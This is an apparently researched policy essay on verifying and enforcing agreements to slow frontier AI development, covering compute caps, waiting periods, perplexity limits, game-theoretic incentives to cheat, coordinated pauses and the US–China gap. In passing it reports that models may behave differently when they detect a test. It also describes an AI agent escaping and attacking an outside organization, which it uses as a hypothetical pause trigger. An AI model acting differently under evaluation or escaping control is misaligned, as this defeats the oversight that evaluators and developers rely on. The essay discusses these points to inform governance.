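Each report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company claims don't advance capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If hidden capabilities research used 5 percent of the compute for all such projects, a sample of 30 would include some of it about 79 percent of the time, and two reports would raise the chance to about 95 percent. The auditor would still have to recognize it as capabilities research, and the sample would miss projects run on any rented chips that the company had left out of its log.

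Dean and Larsen acknowledge their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of total compute, a company with a 15 percent cap could use 21 percent, or two fifths more than the agreement allows.

A start date is much simpler to check, because anyone with access to the job records can see when a large run begins. But research continues during the wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure gives a slightly low estimate. Anthropic's next model could still come out several weeks late, but Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous, which depends more on the research than on any one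 run.

Amodei would rather limit capabilities directly. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds and block any model that crosses one without matching improvements in safety. He did not propose specific values. A company couldn't get around such a limit by training more efficiently. But a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, so a company could make a model look less capable by giving them weak tools or too little time. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and OpenAI expects this to become more common.

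Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. Based on these figures, which are medians of very uncertain forecasts, the 14-day rule could matter more than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model.

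In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and extremely powerful AI, which he considers optimistic. The waits would then total 12 weeks.

The wait is also easy to evade if the rule covers only large improvements. A company that improves a model slightly every week might never produce a "new" model. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

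elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more lasting benefits.

### Measuring progress by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another way to measure progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that companies should track how well their base models predict text. A base model is what pretraining produces, before a company teaches it to reason at length or follow instructions.

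A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one in four, the loss is about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

An average loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.39, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.69. A model with a perplexity of 7.39 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Each 0.1 reduction in loss lowers perplexity by about 9.5 percent.

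OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss, on a portion of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further major capabilities somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A company would need 2.7 years to cut its loss from 0.76 to 0.70 at the older rate, but less than five months at the newer one.

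Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they meet a predefined standard for understanding and monitoring their models. For example, the standard might require them to develop a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. After meeting it, they would set the next limit.

Perplexity has two advantages over most alternatives. A company can calculate it throughout training, so a limit on it could stop a run partway. It also captures gains from better training methods, which a limit on compute misses.

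But a limit on perplexity would miss everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In that time, OpenAI made its models much more capable by training them to reason, and the limit would have barely registered that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this problem.

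Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. The companies could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would also need a shared test text. That text would be hard to choose, because OpenAI's rivals can't use its private code and any company could train on a public text.

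A company that cheats on a benchmark usually wants to look better, but under a limit on progress it would want to look worse. It could leave material resembling the test text out of its training data, so that its model predicted that text badly while improving at everything else. An evaluator would need several secret texts on different subjects to detect this.

Loss may also be a misleading scale for setting limits. Every text contains some randomness that no model can predict, so the loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, evenly spaced limits could allow a bigger jump in capability each time. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the recent acceleration might be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, though thezvi doubts this.

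No comparable figures from other companies are available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. thezvi urged those companies to publish even if the scores can't yet be compared, because each company's trend is informative by itself. Perplexity therefore seems most useful as an early warning alongside tests of finished models, and would be a poor basis for penalties on its own.

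### How quickly companies must detect cheating

In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing. If the companies face the same choice every month, the prospect of losing future cooperation may be enough to keep them to the agreement.

Let *c* be a company's monthly payoff while everyone keeps the agreement, *d* its payoff while it cheats undetected, and *p* its payoff after the agreement collapses, with *d* > *c* > *p*. The discount factor *δ* is how much a payoff next month is worth compared with the same payoff now, so if *δ* is 0.9, a dollar next month is worth 90 cents today. Suppose the other companies detect the cheating after *k* months and then race forever.

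A company that keeps the agreement gets *c* every month, which is worth

*c* + *δc* + *δ*²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − *δ*).

A company that cheats gets *d* for *k* months and *p* from then on, which is worth

[*d*(1 − *δ*^*k*) + *δ*^*k* *p*] / (1 − *δ*).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if *c* ≥ *d*(1 − *δ*^*k*) + *δ*^*k* *p*. Rearranging gives

*δ*^*k* ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *p*).

If *c* = 3, *d* = 5, *p* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. Honesty is then worth 30 points in total. If detection takes six months, *δ*^*k* is about 0.53 and cheating is worth 28.7 points, so the agreement holds. If it takes seven, *δ*^*k* is about 0.48 and cheating is worth 30.9 points, so the agreement fails.

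The result depends heavily on how patient the companies are. They could tolerate a 13-month delay in detection with a monthly discount factor of 0.95, but only three months with a factor of 0.8. At 0.9, a payoff a year away counts for only 28 percent of its value. That is a steep discount, but a company should discount the future more if the contest might end soon. If money loses 1 percent of its value each month and there is a 9 percent monthly chance that a breakthrough makes the agreement irrelevant, the combined factor is about 0.9.

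Rivals that watched only public releases might not detect cheating within six months, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about six months after their training data ended. Rivals could also miss a change of pace entirely. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration in METR's study of Anthropic is clear only when unreleased models are included. METR needed about 11 weeks for that study, which would be fast enough in this example. Embedded evaluators could be faster, as long as the company let them report what they saw.

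Companies could also deposit money that they would lose if they cheated, and the faster cheating is detected, the smaller the deposit can be. In the same example, if detection takes seven months, a deposit of about 1.8 points, less than one month's profit under the agreement, is enough to make complying more profitable than cheating. If detection takes a year, the deposit has to be about 31 points, or more than ten months' profit.

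Harsh penalties do more damage when they are triggered by mistake. If each month brings a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and any alarm ends the agreement forever, the agreement will last 20 months on average even if no company cheats. The companies could instead race for a few months after an alarm and then resume the agreement. A false alarm would then do less damage, but the penalty would also deter cheating less.

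### When a secret lead becomes decisive

The calculation assumes that the other companies can still punish the cheater once they detect the cheating. But if a company secretly built a system that improved itself much faster than its rivals' systems, the company could be too far ahead for their return to racing to matter.

Let *w* be the monthly payoff of a company with such a lead. The condition becomes *c* ≥ *d*(1 − *δ*^*k*) + *δ*^*k* *w*. If *w* is at least as large as *c*, the condition can't hold, because the right side is a weighted average of *w* and the even larger *d*. Patience no longer helps, since the cheater gains both before and after its rivals find out.

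A real company would be unsure whether cheating would give it a decisive lead. Suppose a decisive lead is worth 5 points a month and the other numbers stay the same. The table shows how likely such a lead must be to make cheating worthwhile.

| Time to detect cheating | Highest tolerable chance of a decisive lead |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 44% |
| 3 months | 31% |
| 6 months | 6% |

A longer delay also gives the cheater more time to build its lead. As AI research speeds up, evaluators would have to work faster too.

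A company that feared losing control of its own system would value the prize at less than 5, so the most optimistic company would be the most likely to break the agreement.

### Schemes for coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett set out an early scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which a dangerous test result at one company leads all of them to pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
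2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. They study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract, hire one auditor to test all their models, or follow a law that requires them to pause. They identify antitrust law as one of the main obstacles.

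This scheme is attractive because nobody has to slow down until a test finds something dangerous, and then everyone does. The company that finds the danger would not fall behind its competitors for reporting it. But it would still lose time and sales, so it would have a reason to test less thoroughly. The scheme also needs clear test results, and Anthropic's experience with biological tests shows how ambiguous results can be.

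Later proposals rely more on limits that apply whether or not a model fails a test. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the compute used in training runs, track AI chips to enforce the cap, and ban dangerous research.

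Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offered the US government four options in August:

- Temporarily stop companies from improving frontier models, for example by requiring them to use all their compute to serve customers.
- Require companies to spend at least, say, 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research whose code and results they publish.
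- Let companies use a model for AI research only some months after they finish training it, perhaps nine.
- Set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors enforce it.

They consider the risk limit the best option in theory but the hardest to carry out, because assessors would have to quantify a risk they can barely estimate. Under the second option's publication rule, auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really safety research, because a company would have little reason to do secret capabilities work in a program whose results its rivals could read.

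In a blog post with the same title as their compute disclosure proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable. They also argue that almost any other limit needs similar checks on compute, since a company could otherwise follow the rules on some of its chips and break them on the rest.

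Researchers disagree about how much preparation the US government would need before it could require a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues think it would need almost none. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also favor thresholds followed by a shift of resources away from the riskiest research, but believe this would be impossible without preparation. Among other things, they want the government to speed up development of verification technology. Both views may be right, because a crude pause needs much less preparation than a limit that tries to separate dangerous research from useful work.

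### Companies outside the agreement

A company that doesn't join can take customers from those that do, which in the repeated game lowers members' payoff from keeping the agreement. If that payoff falls from 3 to 2.5 and nothing else changes, the longest tolerable delay in detection falls from six months to four. If it falls to 2, the limit is two months. An outsider can make each member more tempted to cheat, and so weaken the agreement, long before it catches up with them.

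Chinese developers are the outsiders that US companies worry about most. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, judged by release dates, and adds two months because US companies keep their best models internal for longer. It estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without the advantages of following US companies, which include distillation, buying training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copying methods that have already worked.

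ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US policy research group, that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones and that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. On that basis, halving the American labs' compute would set them back only about three months. Cutting the share of compute for capabilities research from 64 percent to 15 percent would set them back about seven months, which is most of a nine-month lead.

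However, Chinese labs would also have weaker American models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before release might not shrink it at all, because if US companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer for new models to copy.

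In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is similarly optimistic, though he puts the US advantage in compute at about nine to one. He argues that this advantage becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research, because more chips can run more AI researchers. The United States could therefore slow down and still have the means to speed up again. He considers several ways this could go wrong, including export controls failing and China pooling its chips.

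These estimates weaken the claim that a US slowdown would give China the lead, but they depend on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which nobody can measure directly. An agreement could allow for this uncertainty by letting members resume if an outsider's model passes a specified test, which would also make it safer to join. An independent body would need to run the test, because each member would gain by declaring that the outsider had caught up.

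If Meta and xAI also stayed out, the members could try to pressure them by withholding chips or cloud services, but that would look like a group boycott.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Google and Meta have been public companies for years, and Anthropic is now public too. Its shares fell below their offer price of $83 in the week before Amodei announced the training delay, according to The Straits Times. They recovered, but a lower share price makes raising money more expensive and the shares less attractive to employees.

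A stock market listing can make a company less patient, because investors judge its results every quarter. If this lowers the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.85, the longest tolerable delay in detecting cheating falls from six months to four. A listing can also make cheating more rewarding, since a surprisingly good model may lift the share price at once. Anthropic's founders have voting control, but it doesn't protect them from a falling share price.

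A listed company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors, so Dean and Larsen want companies to eventually put their compute figures in financial disclosures. They expect directors and chief executives would then check the numbers more carefully themselves. If all the major companies did this, a rival could rely on securities law as well as the auditor. A private company would have less to fear from a false report unless another law covered such reports.

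### Whether an industry body could manage a short pause

The most realistic task for an industry body would be to coordinate a short pause with a clear trigger. Suppose all five US frontier companies agree that if an AI agent escapes and attacks an outside organization, they will all go six weeks without starting a large training run or using a new model for capabilities research. Suppose also that a shared auditor has access to their chip records and each company has put down a deposit.

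The case for such a body starts with the pauses OpenAI and Anthropic have already made separately. A coordinating body could have helped them pause over the same weeks and told each when the other planned to resume, which would have reduced the disadvantage OpenAI complained about.

Checking a short pause is also easier than measuring progress. The auditor only has to determine whether certain large jobs ran on the companies' chips, not how capable a model is. With five members and a limited number of very large data centers, the auditor could watch them closely. A company would also gain little by cheating. In the earlier example, cheating brings an extra 2 points a month, or 3 points over six weeks. If the auditor has an even chance of detecting it, a deposit of more than 6 points, or just over two months' profit, removes the incentive.

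The deposit would be essential because an agreement that operates for only a few weeks a year is worth less to its members than a permanent slowdown, so the threat of ending it is weaker. The auditor would also need the right to announce a violation without the company's consent, which OpenAI's current assessors don't have for everything they learn.

One argument against the plan is that a company has to notice an escape and report it before anyone else can pause, and disclosures in 2026 often took weeks or months. A company would have even more reason to delay if its report stopped the whole industry. The members might then argue about whether the incident qualified. Unlike FINRA, the body could not bar a company from doing business for refusing to pause, and the largest companies might accept losing a deposit, which they could afford, if they thought the stakes were high enough.

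Even if everyone complied, they might gain little. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by only days if other research continues. Stopping the use of new models in research would help more, but it is harder to check because the auditor has to distinguish capabilities research from safety work.

An agreement to pause would be hardest to enforce if the trigger were a dangerous capability rather than an incident. Suppose a company discovers that its new model can do most of the work of building its successor. A pause would be most valuable then, but the company would also be most likely to believe that it could gain a decisive lead. Neither forfeiting a modest deposit nor losing future cooperation would deter it from breaking the agreement.

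An industry body therefore has a reasonable chance of managing a pause after a public incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, when every company has security problems to fix and outsiders already know what happened. It is much less likely to stop a company that privately believes it is about to win. Stopping that company would require someone with the legal power to enter its data centers and halt the run.
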